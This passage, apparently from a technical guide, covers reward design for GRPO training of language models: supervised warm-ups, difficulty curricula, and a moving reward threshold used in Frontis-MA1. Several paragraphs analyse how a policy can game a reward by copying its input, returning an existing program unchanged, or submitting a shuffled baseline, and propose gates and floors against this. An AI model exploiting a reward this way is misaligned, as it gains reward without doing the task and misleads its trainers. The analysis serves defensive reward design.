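Easier tasks help with both silent groups and scarce reward. In the table example, these could be tables with fewer corrupted cells. Under the raw score, easier tables would make copying more attractive. If one cell is bad and a failed repair still gets five more cells wrong, copying scores 0.99, a failure scores 0.94, and an attempt has to succeed 83 per cent of the time to beat copying. With a gate, copying earns 0 on easy tables too, so the designer can use them without strengthening the exploit. The graph experiment suggests including a range of difficulties. If the only error in every easy table is a negative age, the policy may learn only to look for impossible values.

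A supervised warm-up trains the model on examples of good answers before reinforcement learning starts, which raises the success rate directly. If it lifts the rate of complete repairs from 1 to 20 per cent, the share of silent groups of eight drops from 92 to 17 per cent. Obtaining the examples takes work. *Frontis-MA1* used 26,259 of them. Most came from another model's solutions and revisions, which the researchers filtered by running the programs and keeping the good ones.

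A much smaller set may be enough if the designer chooses it well. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each mathematics problem up to 256 times. They picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it just failed to solve within 256, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to those twenty. Then they ran GRPO on a selected range of difficulties, and repeated the cycle three times. When unsolved problems dominated, they widened the range to include easier ones, because training on unsolved problems alone would have produced mostly groups with no learning signal.

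Averaged over five models, the method raised the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary GRPO-style training lowered it by 0.5. The method combines worked solutions with a choice of difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. It also needs hundreds of attempts at every problem before each round, which is quick for arithmetic but not for programs that take an hour to run.

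Both remedies may be unnecessary. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) reports that GRPO could train a 0.6-billion-parameter model when it was given a prompt. Without one, the model started at exactly zero accuracy, even under a reshaped reward. Rewriting the instructions takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying before collecting examples.

### A threshold that follows the policy

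A designer can also move the threshold to where the policy's current answers are. The reward in *Frontis-MA1* has the same shape as the clipped one in *ThetaEvolve*, which kept both ends of its range fixed:

reward = [(s − W) / (B − W)]^α,

with the quantity in square brackets clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Here the range moves. After converting all scores so that higher is better, the researchers set it separately for each task:

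1. B is the best score among the successful programs so far, including the current group.
2. W starts at the 16th-best score, or at the lowest if there are fewer than 16.
3. W then moves down by a quarter of the gap between it and B, so that decent programs still earn something when scores lie close together.
4. If the task has known limits, such as the best and worst scores on a leaderboard, the range can't extend beyond them.

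If the best score is 0.90 and the 16th-best is 0.82, W is 0.82 − 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.80. With α = 1, a program that scores 0.84 gets a reward of 0.4. When the best score rises to 0.94 and the 16th-best to 0.90, W rises to 0.89, and the same program gets no reward.

The policy can't lower this threshold by writing bad programs, because once a task has 16 scores, another low score doesn't change the 16th-best. But the threshold can rise faster than the policy improves. If the history keeps every program, the 16th-best score is in the top 10 per cent after 160 programs and the top 1 per cent after 1,600. A policy that has stopped improving would then clear the threshold less and less often, although the quarter-gap allowance reduces this effect.

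The researchers tested the moving threshold only together with a weighting that concentrates training on the best programs in each group, so the published ablation doesn't isolate the threshold's effect. The combination gave higher best-in-group rewards during training than their earlier reward did. The finished model won medals on 60.6 per cent of attempts at 22 competition tasks, up from 39.4 per cent for the original model with the same search software, but that gain includes the effect of the supervised warm-up.

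The rule can also reward programs that don't beat a trivial baseline. When the model's job is to improve an existing program, returning that program unchanged earns a high reward if it is already among the best. And while a task has fewer than 16 scores, even the worst valid program usually scores above W and earns some reward, so a shuffled sample submission could too. A designer could prevent this second problem by scoring the sample submission once and never letting W fall below that score. But on tasks where few programs beat the sample submission, this would bring back the silent groups.
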